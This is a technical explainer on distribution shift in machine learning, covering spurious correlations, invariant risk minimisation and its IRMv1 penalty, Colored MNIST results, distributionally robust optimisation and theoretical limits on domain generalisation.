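# Invariant learning, distributionally robust optimisation and pretraining data curation as defences against distribution shift

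## Distribution shift and what can be done about it during training

Distribution shift is a difference between the data a machine learning model is trained on and the data it encounters in use. Statisticians treat the training examples as draws from a training distribution, which specifies how often each kind of input occurs and which answers go with it. The test distribution specifies the same things for the data on which people later use or evaluate the model. Much of machine learning theory assumes the two are identical, but in practice they often differ. Arjovsky (2019), in *Out of Distribution Generalization in Machine Learning*, gives the example of a program that learns English-to-French translation from United Nations documents. New UN documents come from the training distribution, but requests from ordinary users have different word frequencies and looser phrasing, so a good score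 on new UN documents is weak evidence of how well the program will translate those requests.

Developers can address distribution shift during training. Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) is a training objective that favours relations between input and answer that hold in every source of training data. Distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) instead minimises the worst expected loss over a chosen set of distributions. Developers can also keep the objective unchanged and select the data, especially for pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from a broad collection of text or images before being adapted to a task.

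AI safety researchers care about distribution shift because deployed models face situations that human supervision during training did not cover. A model that behaved well under supervision may then competently pursue a goal that matched the intended one only in training, a failure known as goal misgeneralisation.

### Cows, camels and pooled data

The standard way to train a model is empirical risk minimisation (ERM). A loss $\ell$ measures how far a prediction is from the correct label, and ERM picks the model $f$ with the smallest average loss over the $n$ training examples, each an input $x_i$ with its label $y_i$:

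$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell(f(x_i),y_i)$$

The examples usually come from several domains. A domain is a source of data with its own distribution, such as one hospital or one image style (papers on IRM call it an "environment"). ERM pools the examples from all domains and ignores where each came from.

*Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) illustrates the problem with a thought experiment about a network trained to tell cows from camels. Most of the cow photographs show green pastures and most of the camel photographs show deserts, so the network can get nearly everything right by labelling green landscapes as cows and beige landscapes as camels. It then fails on an easy picture of a cow on a sandy beach. The landscape is a spurious feature, meaning that it predicts the label in training but its relation to the label can change elsewhere.

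Differences between data sources can suggest that the landscape is an unreliable cue. Arjovsky and colleagues suppose that 80% of the cows stand on grass in photographs from one country and 90% in photographs from another. The link between cows and grass is strong in both places, but it varies, which is a hint that it may vary further. The common practice of shuffling the two collections together removes this hint.

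Real systems make the same mistake. *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (Beery, Van Horn and Perona, 2018) shows that a commercial image-tagging service gave "cow" a confidence of 0.99 for a cow on an alpine pasture but left the animal out of its top five tags for a cow on a beach. Training on far more data has not removed the problem. According to *SwordBench* (2026), the CounterAnimal test set showed that CLIP, a family of models that learn from captioned images, classifies animals decently in their usual habitat but does markedly worse on cases such as polar bears on grass. *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (2025) disputes that backgrounds alone explain the gap. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) tested 15 large vision-language models on questions built around spurious correlations, and the best scored 37.1%. The questions were developed from ones that GPT-4o got wrong, so the test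 was hard by design. *SPELUNKA* (October 2026) still describes vision-language models as prone to spurious correlations.

An average score can hide such failures, so researchers divide the data into groups. The examples in a group usually share both a label and a spurious attribute, such as cows on sand or camels on grass. In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) built the Waterbirds dataset by placing photographs of birds on backgrounds of water or land. Only 56 of its 4,795 training images show waterbirds on land. A network they trained with ERM correctly classified every training image and 97.3% of test images, but only 60.0% of those in the worst group.

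With unlimited data, ERM might not rely on the background. Arjovsky points out that the animal's shape predicts the label perfectly, while grass predicts it only 80% or 90% of the time, so ERM would eventually rely on shape. With finite data, however, a large network can use the background to classify most images and fit the few exceptions one by one.

### What changes and what stays the same

The joint distribution of inputs $X$ and labels $Y$ factors as $P(X,Y)=P(X)\,P(Y|X)$, where $P(X)$ is how often each input occurs and $P(Y|X)$ is how likely each label is given the input. In covariate shift, only $P(X)$ changes. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives the example of a vision model that learned from daytime images and has to work at night. The night images differ in brightness and contrast, but a car in them should still be labelled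 as a car.

When $P(Y|X)$ changes, the same input calls for a different answer. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* (2020) calls this concept shift. *The Distribution Shift Problem in Transportation Networks using Reinforcement Learning and AI* (2025) describes a traffic-light controller whose input is the number of vehicles in each lane. After traffic patterns change, the same counts can be followed by very different traffic over the next few minutes. Such shifts often happen because the input omits something relevant. *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts* (2024) says they are frequent in tabular data because variables are missing. For example, two people with identical census answers may earn different incomes in different places, for reasons the census does not record. In image data, where people mostly agree on the labels, changes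 in the inputs are more common.

Under pure covariate shift, a single rule is correct everywhere, but it is hard to learn well where training data is sparse or absent. Once $P(Y|X)$ has changed, even the best possible rule for the training data can be wrong on the test data, and more data from the training distribution will not fix it. The cow on the beach fits both descriptions, because the correct label stays the same given the whole image but changes given only the colour of the ground.

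*WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020), a collection of ten datasets with shifts from real applications, distinguishes two settings by whether the test data comes from sources included in training. In subpopulation shift, every group occurs in training and only the proportions change. The paper's example is a classifier of toxic online comments, which can learn to associate toxicity with the mere mention of certain demographic identities. Under ERM, its average accuracy was 92.2%, against 56.0% for the worst group.

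Domain generalisation means performing well on a domain that was absent from the training data. In *WILDS*, Koh and colleagues report that a model for detecting tumours in tissue slides was 93.2% accurate on new material from its training hospitals and 70.3% accurate on slides from a different hospital. Some of that drop could be because the new hospital's slides were harder, since the two figures come from different test data. On some other tasks, they checked for this by adding examples from the test domains to the training data. Accuracy at detecting wheat heads in photographs from new countries was 49.6% without such examples and 63.3% with them, so those photographs were not simply harder. Beery and colleagues similarly found an error of 19% on wildlife camera images from locations in their training data and 41% on images from new locations in the same region.

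*Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) shows how a spurious feature can produce such a drop. The researchers trained a network on chest X-rays from two hospital systems with pneumonia rates of 34.2% and 1.2%. Its AUC, the probability that it ranks a random sick patient above a random healthy one, was 0.931 on new patients from those systems and 0.815 at a third. Another network could tell which of the two systems a scan came from more than 99.9% of the time, and ranking patients by hospital alone gave an AUC of 0.861. When the researchers resampled the training data to equalise pneumonia rates at the two hospitals, performance held up at the third, but when they made the rates differ roughly tenfold, the AUC rose at the training hospitals and the gain did not carry over.

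Some problems mix the two settings. A satellite-image task in *WILDS* tests models on images from later years than they were trained on, across world regions that did appear in training. A domain can also be so rare in training that it is nearly unseen.

### Why every method needs an assumption

No training method can cope with every shift. *Hierarchical Domain Generalization* (2026) proves this using two labelling rules that agree on all the training inputs but disagree on some share $\Delta$ of inputs overall. The learner receives the same data whichever rule is true, so it returns the same predictor. Wherever the rules disagree, that predictor is wrong under at least one of them, so its error under one of the rules must be at least $\Delta/2$. For example, if all the cows in the training photographs stand on grass and all the camels on sand, labelling by animal and labelling by ground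 fit the photographs equally well. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) makes the same point about any region of inputs that the training data doesn't cover.

So a developer has to say something about which test distributions are possible. Arjovsky writes the goal as

$$R^{\mathrm{OOD}}(f)=\max_{e\in\mathcal{E}_{\mathrm{all}}}R^{e}(f)$$

where $R^e(f)$ is the expected loss of $f$ in domain $e$, and $\mathcal{E}_{\mathrm{all}}$ contains every domain that might occur. Training data comes from only a few of them. He concedes that the maximum is a crude measure, since one very noisy domain can dominate it. An average weighted by how likely each domain is would avoid that, but such probabilities are hard to state and harder to compute with. Under either measure, success depends on how the unseen domains relate to the seen ones.

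IRM relies on some relation between features and label staying the same in every possible domain, and on the training domains differing enough to expose the relations that change. DRO requires the test distribution to lie in an uncertainty set, which the developer specifies in advance. In group DRO, this set contains all mixtures of predefined groups. Sagawa and colleagues warn against making the set too wide, because guarding against implausible distributions then lowers the model's performance. Pretraining data curation relies on the data containing what the model will need in deployment, so a developer who expects night driving, for example, has to think of including night images.

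ERM is, according to Arjovsky, essentially the best one can do if the test domains are drawn at random from the same pool as the training domains, average performance is what matters, and the developer knows nothing else about the problem. In *An Online Learning Approach to Interpolation and Extrapolation in Domain Generalization*, Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2021) studied a repeated game in which an adversary keeps presenting new domains and the learner updates after each. They proved that, without further assumptions, no algorithm improves on the worst-case guarantee of ERM or a noisy variant of it. Their proof covers strongly convex losses, so it does not settle the question for the deep networks people deploy, whose losses are not strongly convex. Still, to beat ERM, a method needs to use a correct assumption about the problem that ERM does not use.

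### When unlabelled test data is available

Domain adaptation is easily confused with domain generalisation, but it is an easier problem. In its usual unsupervised form, the learner has unlabelled data from the test domain during training, such as a new hospital's scans without the diagnoses (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020, *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*). In domain generalisation, the learner has no data from the test domain during training.

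Unlabelled scans show how the inputs differ, which is only part of what a developer needs to bound the error on the test domain. In a standard bound, that error is at most the sum of three quantities: the error on the training domain, a measure of the discrepancy between the two sets of inputs, and the combined error of the best single classifier for both domains. The developer can roughly estimate the discrepancy by training a second classifier to tell training inputs from test inputs. If it succeeds easily, the discrepancy is large. Measuring the error of the best shared classifier takes labels from the test domain. *From Approximation to Emergence* stresses that if this error is high, making the inputs look alike cannot bring the test error down. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) reports a related impossibility theorem, which shows that a learner can have an error above one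 half even with similar inputs and an unchanged $P(Y|X)$. One recent line of work lets the learner decline to make predictions when the test sample looks too different.

### Between the training domains and beyond them

Researchers often use the terms interpolation and extrapolation to describe which test distributions a method can handle. Rosenfeld and colleagues caution that these terms have no single agreed meaning, but one definition is common in work on DRO. If the training domains have distributions $p^e$, an interpolation is any mixture $\sum_e \lambda_e p^e$ whose weights $\lambda_e$ are non-negative and sum to one. In any mixture of the two cow collections, between 80% and 90% of the cows stand on grass. A collection from a beach town, with 10% on grass, lies outside that range, so it is an extrapolation.

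*Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* goes beyond mixtures by allowing negative weights, which exaggerates the differences between the training domains. If the two cow collections differ only in their backgrounds, the beach town corresponds to a weight of 8 on the first and −7 on the second, since 8 × 80 − 7 × 90 = 10. This extrapolates 70 percentage points beyond the nearer of two training domains that are only 10 points apart. Rosenfeld and colleagues proved that this kind of extrapolation is exponentially harder computationally than interpolation, though it does not require many more training domains.

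Whether a shift counts as interpolation also depends on how the developer divides the data. If the developer uses the four combinations of animal and ground instead of the two countries, a mixture of the groups can contain cows on grass and cows on sand in any proportion, so the beach town becomes an interpolation. This is why group labels are valuable, but a method that uses them well may handle a drastic change in proportions and still be no better prepared for a new domain.

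Reweighting the training data, with positive or negative weights, cannot supply a kind of image that is missing from every training domain. Cohen-Wang, Vendrow and Mądry (2024), in *Ask Your Distribution Shift if Pre-Training is Right for You*, call a shift "in-support" if every test input could reasonably have come from the training distribution, and "out-of-support" if some could not. In their example of a classifier of cats and dogs, if 90% of the cats in training are indoors and 90% of the dogs outdoors, reversing those proportions is an in-support shift. Moving from daytime to night-time photographs is out-of-support, because no weighting of daytime photographs adds night-time ones. To work at night, the model needs features that happen to carry over, or night images from another source, most likely broad pretraining data. If it succeeds because of night images in pretraining, it has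 been trained on that domain, and its score at night is poor evidence of how it would do in a domain absent from its training.

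## How invariant risk minimisation works

IRM grew out of a statistical method for finding causes. Suppose rainfall and fertiliser determine a region's wheat harvest, and the size of the harvest determines the local price of wheat. While the market sets the price, the price predicts the harvest well. If the government fixes it, the price no longer predicts the harvest, but rainfall and fertiliser predict the harvest as well as before.

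*Causal inference using invariant prediction* (Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen, 2015) states the general rule that a label depends on its direct causes in the same way after any intervention on the other variables, as long as nobody intervenes on the label itself. The rule applies only to the complete set of direct causes. For example, the relation between rainfall alone and the harvest can change when farmers start using more fertiliser.

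### Testing subsets of variables

Peters and colleagues use this rule in reverse, looking for causes by finding relations that stay the same. Their procedure, invariant causal prediction, uses measurements of the same variables from several domains. The domains should differ because of interventions, but the researcher doesn't have to know which variables the interventions affected. The procedure regresses the label on each subset of the input variables and tests whether the coefficients and the spread of the errors are the same in all domains. It returns the variables that appear in every subset that passes.

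The procedure rarely returns a variable that is not a direct cause. If each test wrongly rejects an invariant subset at most 5% of the time, the set of direct causes passes with a probability of at least 95%. When it passes, any variable shared by all the passing subsets must be a direct cause. However, the procedure may miss some causes. With a single domain there is nothing to compare, so even the empty subset passes and the procedure returns nothing. More varied domains rule out more subsets and can reveal more causes.

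One of the paper's examples comes from gene-knockout experiments. The activity of one gene varied clearly more in the knockout data than in ordinary observations, which rules out the empty subset. The difference was no longer significant once the researchers accounted for a second gene's activity. The procedure therefore returns either the second gene or, if some other subset without that gene also passes, nothing.

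This works for a table with a handful of meaningful columns, but not for images. The first obstacle is the number of subsets to search. There are $2^d$ subsets of $d$ variables, so a small image of 28 by 28 pixels has about $10^{236}$. Gu, Fang and colleagues (2025) proved in *Fundamental Computational Limits in Pursuing Invariant Causal Prediction and Invariance-Guided Regularization* that deciding whether a useful invariant subset exists is NP-hard, even with linear relations and two domains. Unless P = NP, no efficient algorithm can solve every case.

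Arjovsky considers it a more important obstacle that no fixed subset of pixels has a stable relation to the label "cow", because a cow can appear anywhere in a photograph. It is also hard to say what it would mean for one pixel to cause another. The causal relations hold between the things in the world that the pixels depict. A method for images therefore has to construct features, such as the animal's shape, and look for invariance in those.

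### A cause, a label and an effect

Arjovsky and colleagues introduce IRM with a small artificial problem in which $X_1$ causes the label $Y$, and $Y$ causes $X_2$:

$$X_1 \leftarrow \mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2),\qquad Y \leftarrow X_1+\mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2),\qquad X_2 \leftarrow Y+\mathcal{N}(0,1)$$

Here $\mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2)$ is random noise with mean zero and variance $\sigma^2$. The two training domains have variances of 10 and 20. In each of them, one can find the linear rule for predicting $Y$ with the smallest mean squared error. When the rule uses both inputs, the weights are $1/(\sigma^2+1)$ on $X_1$ and $\sigma^2/(\sigma^2+1)$ on $X_2$. (The paper prints $\sigma$ in these formulas where it means the variance.)

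| Inputs used | Weights, variance 10 | Weights, variance 20 | Error, variance 10 | Error, variance 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $X_1$ only | 1 | 1 | 10 | 20 |
| $X_2$ only | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| $X_1$ and $X_2$ | 0.09 and 0.91 | 0.05 and 0.95 | 0.91 | 0.95 |

ERM on equal amounts of data from both domains gives $X_1$ a weight of about 0.06 and $X_2$ a weight of about 0.94. $X_2$ gets most of the weight because it differs from $Y$ only by noise of variance 1, whereas $X_1$ differs from $Y$ by noise of variance 10 or 20, depending on the domain. Only the rule that uses $X_1$ alone has the same best-fitting weight in both domains, and its training error is more than ten times as large as ERM's.

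The rule that uses $X_1$ alone does better when something interferes with $X_2$. Suppose $X_2$ is stuck at zero in a test domain with variance 10. The ERM rule then has a mean squared error of about 19, against 10 for $X_1$ alone. If $X_2$ is stuck at 100, the ERM rule is off by about 94 on average and its mean squared error is about 8,800, while the error using $X_1$ alone is still 10. Since $X_2$ can take any value, the ERM rule's error has no upper bound.

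But discarding $X_2$ wastes most of the available information if nothing interferes with it. Gu and colleagues make the same point with cows and camels. Suppose the usual background accompanies the animal in 95% of photographs in one training domain and 70% in the other. Ignoring the background is best if the association is fully reversed at test time, but it can reduce accuracy wherever the usual background still accompanies more than half of the animals. Gu and colleagues propose a compromise for linear models, with an adjustable penalty on variables whose relation to the label differs between domains.

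Invariant causal prediction fails here even though the problem has only two inputs. The errors of the rule based on $X_1$ have a variance of 10 in one domain and 20 in the other, so the procedure rejects $X_1$. It also rejects every other subset of the inputs. Methods that select features with the same distribution in every domain discard $X_1$ too, because its variance differs between domains. Arjovsky and colleagues argue that training for the worst of the two domains also fails, because it only interpolates between them.

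### What makes a predictor invariant

IRM splits a model into two parts. A representation $\Phi$ turns the input into features, and a classifier $w$ turns the features into a prediction, so the whole model is $w\circ\Phi$. In a neural network, $w$ could be the last layer and $\Phi$ everything before it. The representation gives an invariant predictor across a set of domains $\mathcal{E}$ if a single classifier is optimal on top of it in all of them:

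$$w\in\arg\min_{\bar w}R^e(\bar w\circ\Phi)\quad\text{for all }e\in\mathcal{E}$$

For squared error and for cross-entropy, the usual loss in classification, the optimal classifier outputs the expected label given the features. The definition therefore requires only that a given set of feature values has the same expected label in every domain where it occurs. The spread around that expectation may differ between domains, which is why $X_1$ qualifies here although invariant causal prediction rejects it.

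The definition doesn't refer to causes, and it applies where a causal graph would be awkward. Arjovsky and colleagues cite the ideal gas law, which holds under many different conditions although it is hard to say which of pressure, volume and temperature causes which. When a causal graph does exist, suppose the possible domains include every intervention that leaves the expected label given its direct causes unchanged, and the noise in the label stays bounded. Then a predictor is invariant across all of them exactly when it relies on the direct causes alone. That predictor also has the smallest worst-case loss. If only some of those interventions can happen, other invariant predictors may exist, and some of them may be more accurate.

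Invariance alone doesn't make a predictor useful. In the example, always predicting zero is invariant, because $Y$ averages zero in both domains. IRM therefore looks for the invariant predictor with the lowest total loss over the training domains $\mathcal{E}_{\mathrm{tr}}$:

$$\min_{\Phi,\,w}\;\sum_{e\in\mathcal{E}_{\mathrm{tr}}}R^e(w\circ\Phi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad w\in\arg\min_{\bar w}R^e(\bar w\circ\Phi)\ \text{ for all }e\in\mathcal{E}_{\mathrm{tr}}$$

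This problem has two levels. The outer level is a search over representations and classifiers. The inner level checks whether each candidate satisfies the constraint, which requires finding the best classifier in each domain separately. Training a neural network takes many thousands of small updates, and each would require a new round of inner searches.

### From the constraint to a gradient penalty

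IRMv1 is a version of invariant risk minimisation that ordinary gradient descent can optimise. Its derivation first replaces the constraint with a penalty that is zero when $w$ is optimal in a domain and positive otherwise. A coefficient $\lambda$ sets the penalty's weight relative to the loss.

The squared distance between $w$ and the optimal classifier for the domain works poorly as a penalty. Suppose the features are $X_1$ and $cX_2$, where $c$ scales how much of $X_2$ the representation includes, and the classifier has weights 1 and 0. Training should push $c$ to zero, but as $c$ shrinks, the optimal classifier's weight on the second feature grows to compensate. With a variance of 10, the penalty is about 83 at $c=0.1$ and about 8,265 at $c=0.01$, then drops to zero at $c=0$, so gradient descent would move $c$ away from the right answer.

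The gradient of the loss with respect to $w$ avoids this problem. For a linear classifier and a convex loss, such as squared error or cross-entropy, the gradient is zero exactly when the classifier is optimal, and computing it requires no inner search. In the same example, the squared gradient is proportional to $c^2$, so it falls smoothly to zero as $c$ does.

A loophole remains as long as training can change both parts of the model. Halving all the features and doubling the classifier's weights leaves every prediction the same but halves the gradient, so the penalty could shrink without any change in what the model does. Arjovsky and colleagues close the loophole by fixing the classifier. This costs nothing in principle, because $\Phi$ can absorb any invertible change to $w$. For linear models they prove that even the number 1 will do as the fixed classifier. The representation then outputs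 the prediction itself, and the objective is

$$\min_{\Phi}\;\sum_{e\in\mathcal{E}_{\mathrm{tr}}}\Big[R^e(\Phi)+\lambda\,\big\|\nabla_{w\,|\,w=1}R^e(w\cdot\Phi)\big\|^2\Big]$$

The gradient in the second term measures how quickly multiplying all predictions by a number slightly above or below 1 would change the loss in a domain. If such rescaling would lower the loss in some domain, the penalty is positive. With $\lambda=0$, only the first term remains, which is ERM with equal weight on each domain.

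In practice, the implementation must estimate the gradient from small random batches of data. Squaring a noisy estimate would make the penalty too large on average, so the implementation multiplies the gradients from two separate batches of the same domain.

IRMv1 enforces a weaker condition than the original definition. A zero gradient means that no other linear classifier would do better on the same features, but a nonlinear one might. Extending the penalty to nonlinear classifiers is difficult because their loss is generally not convex, so a zero gradient does not guarantee that the classifier is optimal.

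### Checking the penalty on the example

For a linear rule $aX_1+bX_2$ in the three-variable example, the gradient is zero when

$$\sigma^2\,(a+2b-a^2-2ab-2b^2)=b^2$$

The rule that uses $X_1$ alone has $a=1$ and $b=0$, which makes both sides of the equation zero for any variance. The ERM rule does not satisfy it in either training domain. Its gradient is about 0.59 in the domain with variance 10, where its predictions are slightly too large, and about −0.59 in the other, where they are slightly too small.

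With one domain, a curve of values for $a$ and $b$ satisfies the equation. Adding the second domain forces both the bracketed term and $b$ to be zero, which leaves only two rules, one that uses $X_1$ alone and one that always predicts zero. Their total losses are 30 and 60 respectively, so two domains are enough here to identify $X_1$ as the cause.

The penalty has this effect only when $\lambda$ is large. The ERM rule has a total loss of about 1.9 and a total penalty of about 0.69, so $\lambda$ must exceed 41 before $X_1$ alone scores better on the combined objective. Even then, the best rule keeps some weight on $X_2$, because adding a small weight on $X_2$ to the rule that uses $X_1$ alone reduces the loss in proportion to that weight, while the penalty grows only with its fourth power. The weight on $X_2$ shrinks towards zero as $\lambda$ increases. In Arjovsky and colleagues' sample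 code, the penalty counts 100,000 times as much as the loss.

They also tested IRMv1 on larger versions of the problem, with ten-dimensional $X_1$ and $X_2$ and three training domains. Some versions had a hidden variable that influenced everything else, and some mixed the inputs together so that no single column was a cause or an effect. In most cases IRMv1 recovered the causal weights with errors orders of magnitude smaller than those of ERM. Invariant causal prediction rejected most of the variables, so it excluded the false causes but also many true ones.

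### Colored MNIST

The best-known test of IRM is Colored MNIST, which Arjovsky and colleagues made from the MNIST collection of handwritten digits. The images get their labels and colours as follows:

1. An image gets a preliminary label of 0 if it shows a digit from 0 to 4, and 1 if it shows a digit from 5 to 9.
2. The final label is the preliminary one, flipped with a probability of 25%.
3. A colour code is the final label, flipped with a probability of 0.2 in the first training domain, 0.1 in the second and 0.9 in the test domain. Images with code 1 are red and the others are green.

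The digit therefore predicts the final label correctly 75% of the time in every domain, while the colour does so 80% and 90% of the time in the two training domains but only 10% of the time in the test domain. The design depends on the label noise, which makes the digit an imperfect predictor, unlike the animal's shape in the cow photographs. Because the colour is the better predictor in training, no amount of data from the same two domains would make ERM rely on the digit instead.

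A classifier that uses only colour should be 80% confident in one domain and 90% confident in the other. This difference is the only evidence that colour is unreliable. No single scaling of the classifier's predictions is right for both domains, so at least one gradient is non-zero, which makes the IRMv1 penalty positive. A classifier that uses only the digit should be 75% confident in both domains, so the same scaling can be right for both.

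Arjovsky and colleagues trained small neural networks ten times with each method. The greyscale model is an ERM network that is given the images without their colours.

| Method | Accuracy in training domains | Accuracy in test domain |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| IRM | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| ERM on greyscale images | 73.5% | 73.0% |
| Best possible invariant model | 75% | 75% |
| Random guessing | 50% | 50% |

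The ERM network relied mostly on colour. Colour alone predicts the label with 85% accuracy over the two training domains together, and no rule based on colour and digit can do better. The network's training accuracy was higher than this, so it probably memorised some individual images too. IRM's accuracy was more than 16 percentage points lower than ERM's in training but almost 50 points higher in the test domain. It came within about 6 points of the greyscale model with no explicit instruction to ignore colour. Its test accuracy varied more from run to run, with a standard deviation of 2.5 points against 0.4 for the greyscale model. The expected label for a given IRM output still differed somewhat between domains, mainly at extreme outputs, where there were few images.

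As with the cows from the beach town, no mixture of the two training domains reproduces the test domain, but a mixture of the four groups defined by label and colour does. The result is evidence that IRM can cope with a reversed correlation, but it provides little evidence about how IRM handles kinds of image that were absent from training.

Getting the result also takes careful tuning. *Implementation of Invariant Risk Minimization*, an independent attempt to reproduce it, reached a test accuracy above 60%, but training was often unstable. When the penalty weight was too high, the network gave the same output for every image and stayed at 50% accuracy. As with always predicting zero in the three-variable example, the penalty vanishes and training cannot recover. When the weight was too low, the network behaved like ERM, with a test accuracy of about 10%. The remedy was to start with no penalty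 and increase it gradually. The original code also starts with less than the full penalty, but raises it in a single jump.

The reproduction's developer stopped training once accuracy was acceptable in all domains, including the test domain, because they found no principled way to choose the stopping point from the training domains alone. Data from the test domain would not be available in real use, and the documentation acknowledges this weakness. The developer suggests setting aside another domain for this choice, which would raise the minimum to four domains: two for training, one for choosing when to stop and one for the final test.

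### How many domains the linear guarantee needs

IRM can only check for invariance across the training domains, but success on new data depends on invariance across all possible domains. Arjovsky gives a simple bound for when this broader invariance holds. Suppose that the loss on any example is at most $C$, that the average training loss is at most $\delta_{\mathrm{err}}$ for every set of feature values, and that the distribution of the label given the features differs by at most $\delta_{\mathrm{inv}}$ between any two possible domains. Then the loss in any of those domains is at most $\delta_{\mathrm{err}}+C\,\delta_{\mathrm{inv}}$. The bound leaves open when invariance across the training domains implies invariance across all possible domains.

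For linear models, Arjovsky and colleagues prove that it does under certain conditions. The label must be a linear function of some hidden variables plus noise that averages zero and is independent of them. The inputs may be any linear mixture of these variables with others that are spuriously related to the label, provided that a linear map can recover the first set. The proof doesn't require a causal graph or normally distributed data. If $\Phi$ is a linear representation of rank $r$, meaning that it keeps $r$ independent dimensions of a $d$-dimensional input, the number of training domains must exceed

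$$d-r+\frac{d}{r}$$

With 100 input dimensions, 200 domains are enough for a representation of rank 1, 53 for rank 50 and 12 for rank 90. For a linear model on 784 pixels that keeps a single dimension, the number is 1,568. A representation that keeps more of the input needs fewer domains, but it can be invariant only if the dimensions it keeps don't reintroduce the spurious relations. These numbers are sufficient but not necessary. In the three-variable example the formula gives four domains, but two were enough.

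The domains must also differ in sufficiently independent ways, a condition that Arjovsky and colleagues call linear general position. Each additional domain then rules out some of the remaining false solutions. They show that the condition fails only in exceptional cases, comparable to three randomly chosen points lying exactly on a line. A developer cannot create domains by splitting a dataset at random, because the parts would all have the same distribution. Splitting by a recorded variable produces real differences, but it can destroy the invariance if that variable is an effect of the label. Peters and colleagues show that a split is safe when the variable does not depend on the label, directly or indirectly. Harvest records could be split by region, for instance, but not by the price of wheat, which depends on the harvest.

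Experimenters often avoid the problem by constructing the domains themselves. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (2026), a study of IRM in text classification, varies the strength of the spurious correlations across training sets. This is a fair test of whether the method works when its assumption holds, but it doesn't show how often data from different hospitals or countries will satisfy that assumption.

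The theory is much weaker for neural networks. Arjovsky gives a nonlinear version of the theorem, which requires the number of domains to be at least the number of parameters divided by the number of features. A network with a million parameters and 100 features would need 10,000 domains. He describes this result as mostly illustrative because he could not show that its version of the general position condition usually holds.

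He also proves a more encouraging result for a family of problems that includes Colored MNIST. In these problems, the label has a hidden cause and a hidden two-valued effect, and the input fully determines both. Two training domains are enough if the effect disagrees with the label at a different rate in each. For almost any such pair of rates, every representation that is exactly invariant across the two domains discards the effect, however flexible the network. But the proof relies on exact invariance of the expected label, which the IRMv1 penalty does not enforce and a finite dataset can only approximate. Outside such favourable cases, *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (2020) and *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) prove that IRM can fail. In a 2022 note on the original paper's web page, Arjovsky and colleagues call making the idea work at scale "a thorny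 problem", though they consider it too early to give up.

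## When invariance across training domains carries over to new ones

A developer who trains a model with IRMv1 and expects it to work in a new domain relies on four premises:

1. Some relation between features and label stays the same in every domain that might occur.
2. The training domains differ enough to expose the relations that change.
3. Among the predictors that are invariant in training, the one with the lowest training loss also does well in new domains.
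4. The gradient penalty accepts roughly the same predictors as the original IRM constraint.

Theorists have tested these premises on problems simple enough to solve exactly. Each premise can fail, but some theorems give conditions under which IRM works.

### When ERM finds the stable relation too

A stable relation gives IRM an advantage over ERM only if ERM fails to learn it. *Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?* (Ahuja, Wang and colleagues, 2020) compares how many examples the two methods need and which solutions they reach with unlimited data.

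Under covariate shift, both methods converge to the same predictor, the expected label given the whole input. Suppose the developer chooses from a finite set of $H$ models whose loss never exceeds $L$. With a probability of at least $1-\delta$, ERM comes within $\nu$ of the lowest possible loss once it has more than

$$\frac{8L^2}{\nu^2}\log\frac{2H}{\delta}$$

examples. For IRM with a large $H$, the 2 in the logarithm becomes a 4. With a million models and $\delta=0.05$, this adds only 4% to the number of examples. The result assumes that every input can occur in every domain, so it does not cover a move from daytime to night-time photographs.

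ERM and IRM give different results when a spurious feature is an effect of the label, or when a hidden variable influences both (confounding). In these cases, ERM keeps using the spurious feature however much data it gets. For linear problems with sufficiently diverse training domains, Ahuja and colleagues proved that IRM comes within a distance of $\sqrt{\epsilon}$ of the correct weights, where $\epsilon$ is the penalty the developer tolerates. The number of examples this takes grows as $1/\epsilon^2$, so halving the distance takes 16 times as many. If the label is a polynomial of degree $p$ in $n$ inputs, the number of training domains in their proof grows as $n^p$. For a quadratic relation in 100 inputs, that is on the order of 10,000 domains.

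They also tested both methods on new variants of Colored MNIST. In one variant, all the labels are correct, and colour correlates with the label only because the researchers kept more images with matching colours. IRM and ERM performed about equally well on it. In another, where the colour depends on whether the label was flipped, IRM had a test error of 45% and ERM 70%, while random guessing would give 50%. Photographs labelled by people resemble the first variant, because the annotator sees the whole image. This theory therefore gives little reason to prefer IRM for the cows and camels, even though ERM may rely on the background when data is limited.

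### More domains than environmental features

*The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* gives an exact count of the training domains that IRM needs in a simple model. The model has two kinds of hidden features. Invariant features $z_c$ have the same relation to the label in every domain, whereas the relation of environmental features $z_e$ to the label depends on the domain $e$. The label $y$ is 1 or −1, and

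$$z_c\sim\mathcal{N}(y\,\mu_c,\sigma_c^2 I),\qquad z_e\sim\mathcal{N}(y\,\mu_e,\sigma_e^2 I),\qquad x=f(z_c,z_e)$$

Each feature therefore has one average for cows and the opposite average for camels, with independent noise around each average. The learner is given only $x$, but $x$ contains enough information to recover all the features. The analysis assumes unlimited data from each training domain, so any failure comes from the objective rather than from sampling error.

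If $f$ is linear, IRM finds the best invariant predictor when there are more training domains than environmental features, apart from degenerate cases. With fewer domains, or an equal number, its best solution relies on environmental features.

For example, suppose there are two environmental features, the greenness of the ground and the brightness of the sky, each with a noise variance of 1. Cows average 1 for greenness and 3 for brightness in one training domain, and 3 and 1 in the other. Neither feature is stable, but their sum averages 4 for cows in both domains, so the same weight on the sum is optimal in both.

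We now add one invariant feature, the animal's shape, which averages 1 for cows and has a noise variance of 1. With equal numbers of cows and camels, a classifier that uses shape alone misclassifies 16% of the images. One that uses shape and the sum of greenness and brightness misclassifies 0.1%. Both classifiers satisfy IRM's constraint, so IRM selects the second, which has the lower error rate. In a new domain where greenness and brightness are both reversed, that classifier is wrong 99% of the time. A third training domain in which greenness and brightness both average 1 would have exposed the problem, because their sum would average 2.

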